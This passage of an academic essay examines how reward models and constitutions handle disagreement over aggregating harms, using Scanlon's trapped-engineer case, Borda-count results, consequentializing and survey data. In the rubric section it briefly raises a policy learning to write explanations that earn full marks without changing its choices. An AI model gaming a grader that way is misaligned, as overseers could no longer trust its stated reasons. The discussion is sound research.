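Suppose a hundred annotators disagree about Scanlon's engineer, who is getting painful shocks while ten million people watch the match. Seventy think the viewers' losses add up to more than his pain, and would keep the broadcast on. The other thirty would free him however many people were watching. A score that sums losses can represent the majority's view, and a score with a ceiling can represent the minority's, but if developers pool the labels, the resulting score represents neither view.

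### A gap that measures agreement

The best-fitting reward gap is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of keeping the broadcast on. This gap reflects how many annotators agree, but policy training uses it as a measure of how much better one response is. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy keeps the broadcast on about 4,800 times for each time it frees the engineer.

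The pooled score also matches neither group's view as the audience grows. With ten viewers, everyone would free the engineer. Suppose half of the seventy switch to favouring the broadcast by 10,000 viewers and the rest by ten million. The broadcast's score minus the engineer's then rises from about −0.6 at 10,000 viewers to 0.85 at ten million, where it stops because the other thirty never switch. The gap should keep growing if the seventy are right that ten billion viewers would outweigh the engineer by far more than ten million do, and it should never rise above zero if the thirty are right that no number outweighs him.

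Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's label for each pair before fitting the reward model. This removes the thirty dissenting judgments from the data, so this pair looks like one on which everyone agreed.

Whether that is a mistake depends on why developers consult annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, so the designers can overrule the thirty or discard their labels as noise. They may supply evidence, and if the question is what the community believes, the 70–30 split is the answer. Or they may have the authority to settle the matter as a representative sample of the public.

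If annotators have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, particularly when people who lose on one issue can win on others. Annotators in the minority who reject adding up harms have little chance of winning elsewhere, because they would be outvoted on every prompt that sets one large harm against enough small ones.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled ranking may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which annotator gave it. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged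 over the other responses.

The proof is short if developers compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b),$$

where both sums count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The right side is the response's actual support, and the left side is the support that the scores predict. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

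Suppose 60% of annotators favour continuing the broadcast and 40% would free the engineer now. A third response is to free him in ten minutes. Everyone thinks this is worse than freeing him now, because it interrupts the match for just as long and prolongs his pain.

| Response | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the broadcast on | 1st | 3rd | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
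| Free him now | 2nd | 1st | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |
| Free him in ten minutes | 3rd | 2nd | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20% |

Freeing him now gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer this to keeping the broadcast on, but only 40% do.

The late rescue helps the minority only because the prompt rescue easily beats it. If the third response left him until ten minutes after the final whistle, the broadcast would be the one that easily beats it. With a 70–30 split, it takes two late-rescue responses to reverse the ranking. The result therefore depends on which responses developers happen to sample.

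Language models make this worse by producing many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal to give less weight to responses that have many near-copies. Developers then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies. Responses that differ by only a few words, such as "free him now" and "free him in ten minutes", can express different moral views.

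Annotators can also exploit a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely mark the late rescue as better than the prompt one, the prompt rescue's count drops to 40% and the broadcast wins.

### Axioms for reward learning

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking the reward model can express, the model's scores reproduce that ranking.

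The example with the late rescue violates majority consistency. Majorities prefer the broadcast to either rescue, and everyone prefers the prompt rescue to the late one, but the prompt rescue gets the highest score. Pareto optimality holds in that example, as it always does when each response can have any score.

However, real reward models can't score each response separately. Ge and colleagues study a simple version in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and they assume that every annotator's ranking fits some set of weights. They prove that Bradley–Terry learning can still fail both axioms, as can a broad family of methods that minimise a convex loss. Changing the weights to fit one comparison affects all the others, so the best overall fit can reverse a unanimous preference. For example, annotators might agree only that a prompt rescue is better than a late one,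 and the reward model could still rank the late one higher. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work finds the same failure in richer kinds of reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also addresses this problem.

Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, but it would do little for a minority moral view. Pareto optimality protects only preferences that every annotator shares, and majority consistency requires the scores to match the majority's preferences.

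### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores with a probability for each. A response that divides annotators gets a wide range. They tested the method on data in which some labels marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the test prompts, which were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

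One version of the distributional model did worse, at 32%, when the researchers ranked answers by their average score, but the figure fell to 13% when they used the bottom 1% of the range. The model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard reward model.

Ranking by the bottom of the range penalises answers that are very bad by one standard. But in the engineer's case, each response is the worse one for at least thirty annotators, so both could score badly. A compromise that neither group thinks is right might then win, such as a five-minute interruption that dulls the shocks without freeing him. The ranges also don't record that the same thirty people object on similar prompts, so developers can't recover anyone's whole view from the ranges.

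A mixture of reward models can keep different moral views intact. Developers can group annotators by how they choose and fit one model to each group, or fit a small set of models whose combined choices reproduce the observed splits among annotators. One model could then add up viewers' losses while another always puts the engineer first.

Identifying the mix of views requires more than one comparison from each annotator, because with only one, a 50–50 split could come from indifference or from two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions. An annotator who would free the engineer when ten million people are watching may still accept aggregation above a higher threshold, so it would help to ask her again about ten billion.

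The policy still has to answer the user. It could present both views, follow the one closest to the user's own, or pick one of the reward models at random. A random pick would favor freeing the engineer 30% of the time, although no annotator proposed deciding at random.

Developers could also train the policy to satisfy whichever group is least satisfied:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_g(x, y)\,\big],$$

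where $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. Suppose each group gives its preferred response a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. If the policy frees the engineer with probability $p$, the thirty get an average of $p$ and the seventy get $1-p$, so the best policy frees him half the time. It would do the same if only one annotator in a hundred wanted to free him.

The result also depends on how developers scale the scores. If the minority's scores run from 0 to 10 because its members are unanimous and fitting the model has widened the gap between their scores, the groups are equally satisfied when $p$ is 1/11. The minority then gets its way less often because its scores are larger.

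### Fairness to the people affected

These methods can make training fairer to annotators without making the model's decisions fairer to the people affected. If every annotator wanted to watch the match, each method would leave the engineer where he is without being unfair to any annotator. Following a single annotator who always helped the person in most pain would protect him, even if every other annotator disagreed. Training the policy to satisfy the least satisfied group of annotators helps that group, which may be the one that wants to watch the match.

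Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' labels. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students come from such families and each loses 1 unit of welfare from the nuisance of reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average welfare by 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

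If the information were worth only 1 unit to each low-income student, including it would bring an average loss of 0.6, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Recovering it would help the low-income students in the original example, but averaging still adds up gains and losses across people, which a non-aggregationist would not accept as the basis for the decision.

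### What people choose as a compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) directly tested how people think gains to different groups should be combined. They asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. They compared two rules: the utilitarian sum, which adds the groups' gains, and the Nash product, which multiplies them. They call the Nash product contractualist because it comes from the theory of how bargainers reach agreement.

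In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by \$1 for one group and \$101 for each of the other two groups. Another cuts it by \$51 for all three. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios with gains of 1, 51 or 101. The researchers tested 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed, using four kinds of benefit: shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives and lower costs. They collected 216 answers under each of four conditions, which differed in the charts participants saw.

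| Charts | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the utilitarian sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would give each rule about 72 answers. Participants favoured the product both with the area chart, which displayed the sum, and with the volume chart, which displayed the product. They also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

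The experiment is evidence against a plain sum, but it doesn't show that people reject aggregation. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the gains' logarithms. Suppose freeing the engineer raises his welfare from 1 to 101 and lowers each viewer's from 101 to 100. Under a plain sum, 101 viewers are enough to outweigh him, while the Nash product requires 464, since $\log 101 / \log 1.01$ is about 463.8. Because the groups in the experiment were all the same size, the answers don't show whether participants think enough small losses can outweigh a large one.

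### A model with eight sets of weights

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes an attempt to learn how people would share out scarce humanitarian aid without averaging their moral views into one. Nowak cites the Borda count result as a reason not to fit a single score to judgments from many cultures. The model contains eight "experts", each a list of weights on seven ethical criteria and some features of the recipients. A small network called a gate sets how much each expert counts for a given participant, using information such as language, country and time taken to answer.

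To test whether the model could find distinct views, Nowak simulated a population with eight moral types, which made about 98 million usable choices, and hid the types from the model. When Nowak matched the model's groups to the hidden types, about 84% of sessions were in the right group. But each simulated type had fixed weights on the criteria, as the experts do. Someone who accepts limited aggregation may have no such weights, because on that view whether a small claim counts depends on what it competes with. Nowak has not trained the model on real judgments. Before launch, the questionnaire had collected only 206 responses from 12 people, all from testing.

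AllotNet keeps participants' views separate only while it learns from them. Its planner applies one set of weights to everyone and spends the budget to maximise the sum of welfare across households. It produces a queue for human review and cannot reject anyone by itself. In a test on 400,000 synthetic households, the planner gave aid to 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores. It passed over the household ranked 281st, which was 97% short of what it needed for basic expenses, because helping it would have cost too much. It helped the household ranked 221,544th, which was 6% short, because a small payment closed the gap completely.

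## If the verdicts match, are the reasons captured, and do written principles do better?

A developer who wants a reward model to put the trapped engineer first only needs it to give "free him" the higher score. The model doesn't have to capture anyone's reasons for freeing him. Philosophers have long argued about a similar move called consequentializing. It starts with a moral theory that doesn't tell people to produce the best outcome, and ranks outcomes so that producing the best one always matches the theory's verdicts.

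### Building a theory into the outcomes

In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described the method, which is to identify the features of an action that matter in the theory and count them as part of the outcome. An outcome here includes the act itself and everything else that would be true if someone performed it. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise makes the outcome worse, and if the ban is absolute, avoiding a broken promise takes lexical priority over everything else.

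The recipe also works for the engineer's case. It counts "a man stayed in agony so that others could watch football" as a bad feature of an outcome that no amount of football can make up for. Helping him then ranks above the football, without adding up anything across viewers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a more mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This doesn't require understanding the theory. Fitting a reward model to labels is similar because it gives higher scores to the responses annotators chose, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

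Philosophers consequentialize for different purposes. Douglas Portmore finds something compelling in the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, and wants to keep that idea while avoiding utilitarianism's unattractive verdicts. Dreier makes the bolder claim that a theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that these arguments conflict, because if the theories are identical, one can't be more attractive than the other.

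Seth Lazar consequentializes a theory to work out what it implies when outcomes are uncertain, because decision theory requires numbers. He does not claim that the numbers explain anything. A developer who trains a reward model is in much the same position.

The recipe also works in the other direction. Someone could define "respect for humanity" as maximising happiness, and so produce a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. So a view isn't necessarily about maximising something just because scores can reproduce it.

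### Brown's three conditions

Some theories resist the recipe. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent and a menu of options and returns the permissible ones. He proves that a single complete ranking of outcomes can reproduce the rule, with the top-ranked options always being exactly the permissible ones, if and only if the rule meets three conditions:

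- **Agent neutrality:** which options are permissible doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option on every menu is permissible.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another is wrong on some menu, the wrong one is never right on a menu that includes the right one.

Theories of rights often violate agent neutrality. Many people think that Ann must not kill one person even to stop Ben from killing two. If Ann and Ben each had to choose between a world where only Ann kills and a world where only Ben does, then under such a theory each should choose the world where the other kills. One shared ranking can't place each world above the other. This is a minor problem for a reward model that scores a single policy, because its scores only have to cover what that policy should do. The scores can also reflect who is asking, since David's prompt asking whether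 he may keep his own drug differs from a rescuer's prompt about the same drug.

A theory with several absolute prohibitions can produce moral dilemmas, because an agent may be unable to avoid breaking one of them. Some versions of limited aggregation can too, because they permit an option only if no other option beats it. If three rescues form a cycle, each is beaten by another, so none is permissible. A reward model always gives at least one response the top score. A low top score can't show that even the best response is wrong, because only the gaps between scores carry information. The model can still favour a response that tells the user every option is wrong.

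Brown illustrates a violation of dominance with a theory that permits any option whose total well-being is at least 80% of the best available. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and the options with 100 and 80 are both right. A fixed ranking would have to place 100 above 80 in the first set and equal to it in the second.

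Taurek's view violates dominance in the same way. If a rescuer can use a drug to save either David, five strangers, or those five and a sixth, saving David is permissible but saving only the five is wrong. If the rescuer can no longer save all six strangers, saving the five becomes permissible, even though the rescuer could still save David.

Voorhoeve's rule also fails this condition. It can forbid preventing broken fingers when someone is dying and require it when nobody is, even though preventing serious injuries is an option in both cases. Maximin and a score with a ceiling both satisfy all three conditions. Dominance is therefore the hardest of the three for the non-aggregative and limited views to satisfy.

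Someone could answer that how good an option is depends on what else is available. Brown replies that many different rankings would then fit the theory equally well, so there would be no single "good" for everyone to maximise. That is a reason not to call the theory consequentialist, but it need not be a problem for a developer whose reward model takes all the available options as input, because any scores that fit the theory would be enough.

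### The missing explanation

Even when the verdicts match perfectly, critics say that the consequentialized theory gives the wrong explanation. Portmore notes that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could agree about which acts are right and still disagree about why. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross objected in the early twentieth century that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. If so, the badness can't be what makes breaking the promise wrong.

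In a more recent example from Christopher Howard, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation is that you must refuse because the sixth person's value makes it wrong to treat her as a mere means. Howard argues that the consequentialized theory has to appeal instead to your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which is self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the victim's value can explain why you should prefer not to kill her, and that this preference, which ranks the outcomes, can then explain why killing her is wrong.

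This reply may work for the consequentialized theory, but it doesn't help much with reward models. A philosopher can write down where a ranking came from, but a reward model's scores contain only the ranking.

Schroeder describes a distinction between wrong acts that a single ranking tends to hide. Some acts, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, seem wrong even though they have better results than the permitted alternatives. A consequentialized ranking puts these acts, at best, just below the least good permitted act, beside quite different acts such as giving slightly too little to charity.

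On the middle position that Parfit described, leaving the engineer trapped for the sake of a large enough audience also has the better result but is still wrong. The act's score would look the same if his pain simply outweighed the viewers' losses.

Schroeder also warns that the format can push people towards simple sums. The example is a 1996 article by the health economist Christopher Murray about disability-adjusted life years, a measure of population health that governments use to compare treatments. Murray proposed adjusting the basic measure for an ethical value only if many people, after deliberation, held that value for persuasive reasons. He cited much evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but left distribution out because the evidence was conflicting and the basis for the concern was contentious, so the plain sum remained the default. A developer who starts with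 average scores and waits for agreement before changing them could likewise end up keeping them.

### Does a score express a value, a reason or a permission?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what kind of moral claim a reward could express. They distinguish permissibility, which an act either has or lacks, from goodness and the strength of a reason for or against an act, which both come in degrees. Since a reward also comes in degrees, they conclude that it could express a value or a reason, but not a permission.

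On their account, permissions come later, from the policy. An act is right if it is part of the policy that earns the most reward. This helps explain why equal scores can't express Taurek's claim that a rescuer may save either David or the five.

Knoks and Slavkovik think it is strained to treat rewards as reasons. People usually have several reasons for and against an act, but the act gets only one reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, while rewards are numbers, which can always be added together.

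They illustrate this with a man who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a drowning child on the way. He must save the child, but the promise still counts, which explains why he feels he should apologise to his friend. A score for "save the child" shows that saving the child took priority, but not that a promise counted against it.

Non-aggregative views and their rivals disagree about this kind of detail. Someone who adds up harms and frees the engineer thinks the viewers' losses counted but were too small to outweigh his pain. On Scanlon's newer view, the viewers' enjoyment is irrelevant while a man is in great pain. The two views can produce the same gap between "free him" and "wait", but they differ over whether more viewers could have changed the answer, and perhaps over whether the broadcaster owes its viewers an apology.

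A reward is more naturally treated as a measure of how good an act is, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that an act can be good in some respects and bad in others. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. A vector reward can give each respect its own number. But if the numbers have a fixed order of priority, the same consideration takes priority in every situation, and Knoks and Slavkovik note that most philosophers reject this. A promise may matter less than a child's life in one case and more than somebody's welfare in another.

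### When the same labels support different rules

The reasons matter in practice because they determine how the model judges new cases. Suppose the engineer's welfare is 10 if he has to wait and 60 if his colleagues free him. Each viewer has a welfare of about 80 and loses 0.01 if the broadcast stops. No comparison in the training data involves more than a thousand viewers, and annotators always choose to free him.

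At least three rules fit these labels. A reward model could learn to favour the larger total welfare, the better outcome for whoever is worst off, or the side where one person stands to lose the most. The table compares the rules on a case like those in training and on two new ones. In the last case, one of the thousand viewers is a hospital patient in worse pain than the engineer. Her welfare is 6 if the broadcast continues, because the match distracts her, and 5 if it stops.

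| What the reward model tracks | A thousand viewers | Ten million viewers | A thousand viewers, including the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Free him | Wait | Free him |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | Free him | Free him | Wait |
| Largest individual loss | Free him | Free him | Free him |

More labels from cases like the first wouldn't distinguish the three models, and neither would a test of accuracy on similar cases, because all three would pass. An annotator could settle most of the question by explaining that she chose the engineer because no viewer had nearly as much at stake, but a comparison label records only her choice. Developers can supply the reason through written values, as long as the training method preserves what they wrote.

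### Hard constraints

A hard constraint forbids certain actions however much good they would do. "Never leave a person in severe pain to spare others an inconvenience" protects the engineer no matter how many viewers there are, without adding anything up. A constraint can also mention numbers. If people may kill one person only to save at least fifty, Kamm suggests treating this as an absolute right not to be killed to save fewer than fifty, which is never overridden because the limit is part of the right itself.

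Constraints are much less useful for choosing between people with similar claims. A rule against leaving anyone in severe pain doesn't help a rescuer choose between two people in severe pain when she can reach only one. A rule against abandoning anyone to die would forbid both options when she has to choose between saving David and saving the five.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models avoids such conflicts by limiting its hard constraints to Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to prevent one. Claude can satisfy all the constraints by refusing to act, so they can't create a dilemma. In Brown's terms, the constraints violate agent neutrality but meet the condition that some option is always permissible. For most other harms, the constitution lists severity and the number of people affected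 among many factors to consider, and leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. It doesn't settle whether small harms to many people can outweigh a severe harm to one.

A program can enforce some constraints directly, for example by blocking access to a file. But deciding whether a person is in "severe pain" or whether a loss is an "inconvenience" takes judgment. If a grading model makes that judgment, it may estimate an 80% chance that a response breaks the rule, and developers then have to choose a cutoff. If they instead subtract a penalty during training, enough reward from elsewhere can outweigh it, so the policy learns to trade off a rule that was written as absolute against other rewards.

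### Rubrics

A rubric can cover more than the final recommendation, such as whether a response identifies the person with the most at stake, compares people's claims one at a time, and tells the user when either choice is permissible. A grader marks the response on each item, and developers usually combine the marks into one score.

That last step can undo a priority. Suppose a rubric gives 40% of the marks for putting the most urgent claim first and 15% each for accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone. A response that leaves the engineer trapped but meets the other four criteria scores 0.6, while one that frees him but fails the other four scores 0.4. The minor criteria together outweigh the most important one, even though no harms to different people have been added together. Developers can prevent this by giving zero to any response that fails the most important criterion.

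Checking the stated reasons is also weak because a policy might learn to write an explanation that earns full marks without changing its choice. Developers would need to vary the number of viewers and the severity of the engineer's pain to find out whether the policy's choices follow its explanation.

### Constitutions

A written constitution can state almost anything that a philosopher can, including when a claim is irrelevant and when people may choose freely. How much of this survives training depends on the method. As *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and rewrites its own responses using the constitution, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten responses. They then sample new answers, have a model evaluate these against the constitution, and train a reward model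 on the evaluations.

The fine-tuning stage doesn't need a score, because the model learns to imitate whole texts, which can contain reasons, exceptions and advice such as "you may save either". The reward model, however, reduces each answer to a score, so it has the same problems with cycles, permissions and changing menus as a reward model trained on human comparisons.

A constitution can also leave the central question open. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions of ten articles each for *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. Their deontological constitution, which is based on duties and rights, includes two articles that seem to reject aggregation. One forbids using a person merely as a means and doesn't allow the sum of harms to others to override a person's rights. The other, which draws on Scanlon, permits only principles that nobody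 could reasonably reject.

Neither article settles the engineer's case. Colleagues who wait for the final whistle leave him in pain, but they arguably don't use him as a means. The article on reasonable rejection doesn't specify whether people may combine their objections, so it is compatible with both Scanlon's 1998 view and his revised 2025 view. The final article allows exceptions in catastrophes but doesn't define how many people must be at risk.

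The consequentialist constitution is flexible too. It requires aggregation across individuals, but it accepts several methods, including adding up total welfare, giving extra weight to people who are worse off, and comparing whole outcomes without summing their parts. Whoever applies either constitution has to fill the gaps it leaves. In Constitutional AI, a model usually does this, drawing on whatever moral assumptions it already has.

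### Bargaining as a target for alignment

Two recent proposals would build contractualism into an AI system's decisions, but they use very different ideas of a contract. Levine and colleagues start from the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since working this out takes a lot of resources, they want an AI system to use less demanding methods when they are good enough. It might follow a simple rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation in an unusual one.

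They suggest measuring how good an arrangement $x$ is by the Nash product of everyone's gains. The system would then choose the method $m$ that maximises the expected product minus the cost of using the method:

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method reaches, $\Delta u_i$ is the gain to person $i$ compared with no agreement, and $C$ measures the resources used, such as computing time. The formula reduces the contract to a single number to maximise.

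This kind of bargain gives the engineer little protection. An agreement has to leave everyone better off than they would be without it. If the match would otherwise stay on the air, freeing him makes every viewer slightly worse off, so they have no reason to agree.

The viewers might agree to a general policy in advance, because any of them could be the next person trapped. But the number of viewers would still matter. With the welfare figures used above, suppose each person is equally likely to be the engineer or any one of $N$ viewers. A policy of stopping the broadcast gives each person an expected gain of $50/(N+1)$ and an expected loss of $0.01N/(N+1)$, so each gains on balance only if $N$ is below 5,000. Above 5,000, the viewers' losses add up to more than the engineer's. A bargain between self-interested people who don't know who they will be therefore gives the same answer as adding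 up the losses.

Levine and colleagues note that developers could use another ideal, such as Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. Their general idea of saving effort on easy cases doesn't depend on the product of gains.

They tested it by prompting four models to make moral decisions in different ways. One set of cases involved AI agents and had 120 easy and 120 hard examples. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to open a collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator to ask. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit.

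| Prompt | Accuracy | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Find and follow the relevant rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Highest |
| Choose between these methods first | High on easy cases, better than rules on hard ones | In between |

Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a simulated bargain would recommend, so it isn't surprising that simulated bargaining did best. The results suggest that models can identify when a rule needs a closer look. They don't show how the models would judge the engineer's case, because nobody has to lose in the hard cases.

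### Letting the strongest objection win

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) follows Scanlon's 1998 theory much more closely. Its system builds arguments for and against an action from individual reasons. Each reason belongs to one person, concerns one value, such as privacy, and is weighted by how strongly the action affects that value from that person's point of view. The system discards reasons below a minimum weight. It then compares the opposing arguments, and a stronger argument defeats a weaker one regardless of how many arguments each side has.

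In their worked example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The smoker's interest in privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. The argument from privacy is stronger, so the robot keeps the secret. The result would be the same if ten more relatives each had an interest of weight 2 in knowing.

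The engineer also wins against any number of viewers if his reason has a weight of 9 and each viewer's has a weight of 2. The system depends only on which of two people's reasons is stronger, so it passes the test for non-aggregative theories in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*. A reward model could reproduce the system's verdicts on two options by giving each option the weight of the strongest reason in its favour.

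In the choice between David and the five, all six people have equally strong reasons, so the opposing arguments defeat each other and the system accepts neither. It has no equivalent of Scanlon's tie-breaking argument, which would favour the five. It also cannot express limited aggregation, because it never adds reasons together and its minimum weight is fixed in advance instead of depending on the competing claims.

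Marcos-Vidal and colleagues haven't tested the system beyond this worked example. They acknowledge that people could exaggerate how much they care about something to win. In practice, they expect designers to set the weights or a system to infer them from context. Much of the moral judgment therefore lies in assigning the weights, although the system never adds them together.

### Does training on reasons change how a model generalises?

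Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether models trained on similar verdicts but different reasons later behave differently. They first trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful, without any safety training. A larger model then rewrote its answers to harmful requests according to each constitution. Besides the deontological and consequentialist constitutions, they used one based on virtue and one that made the AI subordinate to humans. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each set of rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

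When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all the rewritten answers were refusals. The consequentialist answer explained that sabotage would hurt the colleague and damage trust within the team. The deontological answer appealed to the colleague's dignity and rights, regardless of the consequences. A label recording only whether the model refused would have been the same for both.

The researchers then used 360 items to ask the trained models whether they would endorse moral statements, such as one about always following moral rules even when breaking them would cause less harm. Models trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones than the starting model did. Models trained on deontological answers shifted the other way. The pattern held even when all the safety examples came from one narrow category, such as harassment.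 The results for the subordinate constitution were less clear, partly because one of those models hedged so much.

The choice of reasons also affected safety on unfamiliar requests. The consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based models refused to spread misinformation about equally well when their training examples covered many kinds of harm. But when the researchers trained the models on a narrow category and removed examples involving misinformation, the consequentialist model did worse than the other two.

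This is good evidence that reasons in training text can affect more than the cases they accompany, but it comes from a small model that learned by imitating answers, without a reward model. The training answers used each theory's vocabulary heavily, which may have made it easy for the model to recognise and endorse similar statements later. A model that endorses duties over consequences might still leave the engineer in pain if the audience were large enough.

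Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on examples resembling the test improved the test results, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

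The comparison suggests that a developer who wants a model to reject aggregation should train it on explanations of why the engineer's claim comes first, as well as on cases in which he wins. Explanations that cover settings as different as medicine and public spending may generalise better than thousands of such cases. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour, and a model can behave well by most people's standards while still adding up small harms.

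Reasons learned in training might still fail to carry over to new settings. When a user asks about Scanlon, a model might explain well why the viewers' losses shouldn't be added together, but then add together similar losses when it schedules repairs for a power company.

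## What do annotators and current models do when numbers and stakes conflict?

A reward model can learn from comparisons to reject adding up harms only if annotators reject it too. Surveys suggest many people do, at least when the harms are very unequal.

### How people weigh many small harms against a few large ones

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked 389 UK adults to advise a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal illness. In the first question, the other would cure a nail disease that causes minor discomfort; in the second, it would cure paraplegia. Participants first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal illness then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to deserve equal priority, or that no number would be enough.

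For the nail disease, 71% said that no number would be enough, but for paraplegia only 13% did. Across both answers, 33% of participants fitted limited aggregation, 12% always put lives first, and 12% accepted aggregation in both cases. The other 44% fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal illness and 100 of paraplegia. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that Taurek's view could explain some of these answers, if people are allowed to save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life.

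Suppose annotators with these views compared 100 lives with increasing numbers of nail cures. At least 71% would always choose the lives, so the best-fitting score gap in favour of the lives would never fall below $\log(71/29)$, or about 0.9. Enough cures for paraplegia could still score higher than the lives. A score with a ceiling for nail cures fits both results. But the survey didn't ask anyone to choose between nail cures and cures for paraplegia, so we can't tell from it whether the people who accept limited aggregation would produce a preference cycle.

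In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff found even stronger resistance to aggregation in a smaller US sample of 77. Participants considered a hospital manager who could open one operating room, either for ten patients per quarter with a fatal condition or for a larger number with a milder one. They also compared the milder conditions with each other. The table gives the share who said no number of patients with the milder condition could outweigh the ten.

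| Condition of the ten patients | Against constant headaches from a benign growth | Against knee damage | Against a small cyst on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Constant headaches | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Overall, 58% of participants gave this answer for some pairs, 39% for every pair, and 3% for none. More than half refused to trade even between headaches and knee damage, which participants rated fairly close in severity. Many people therefore seem willing to reject an early step in the argument from a death to a headache, although the gaps in severity between these pairs are larger than the steps in that argument have to be.

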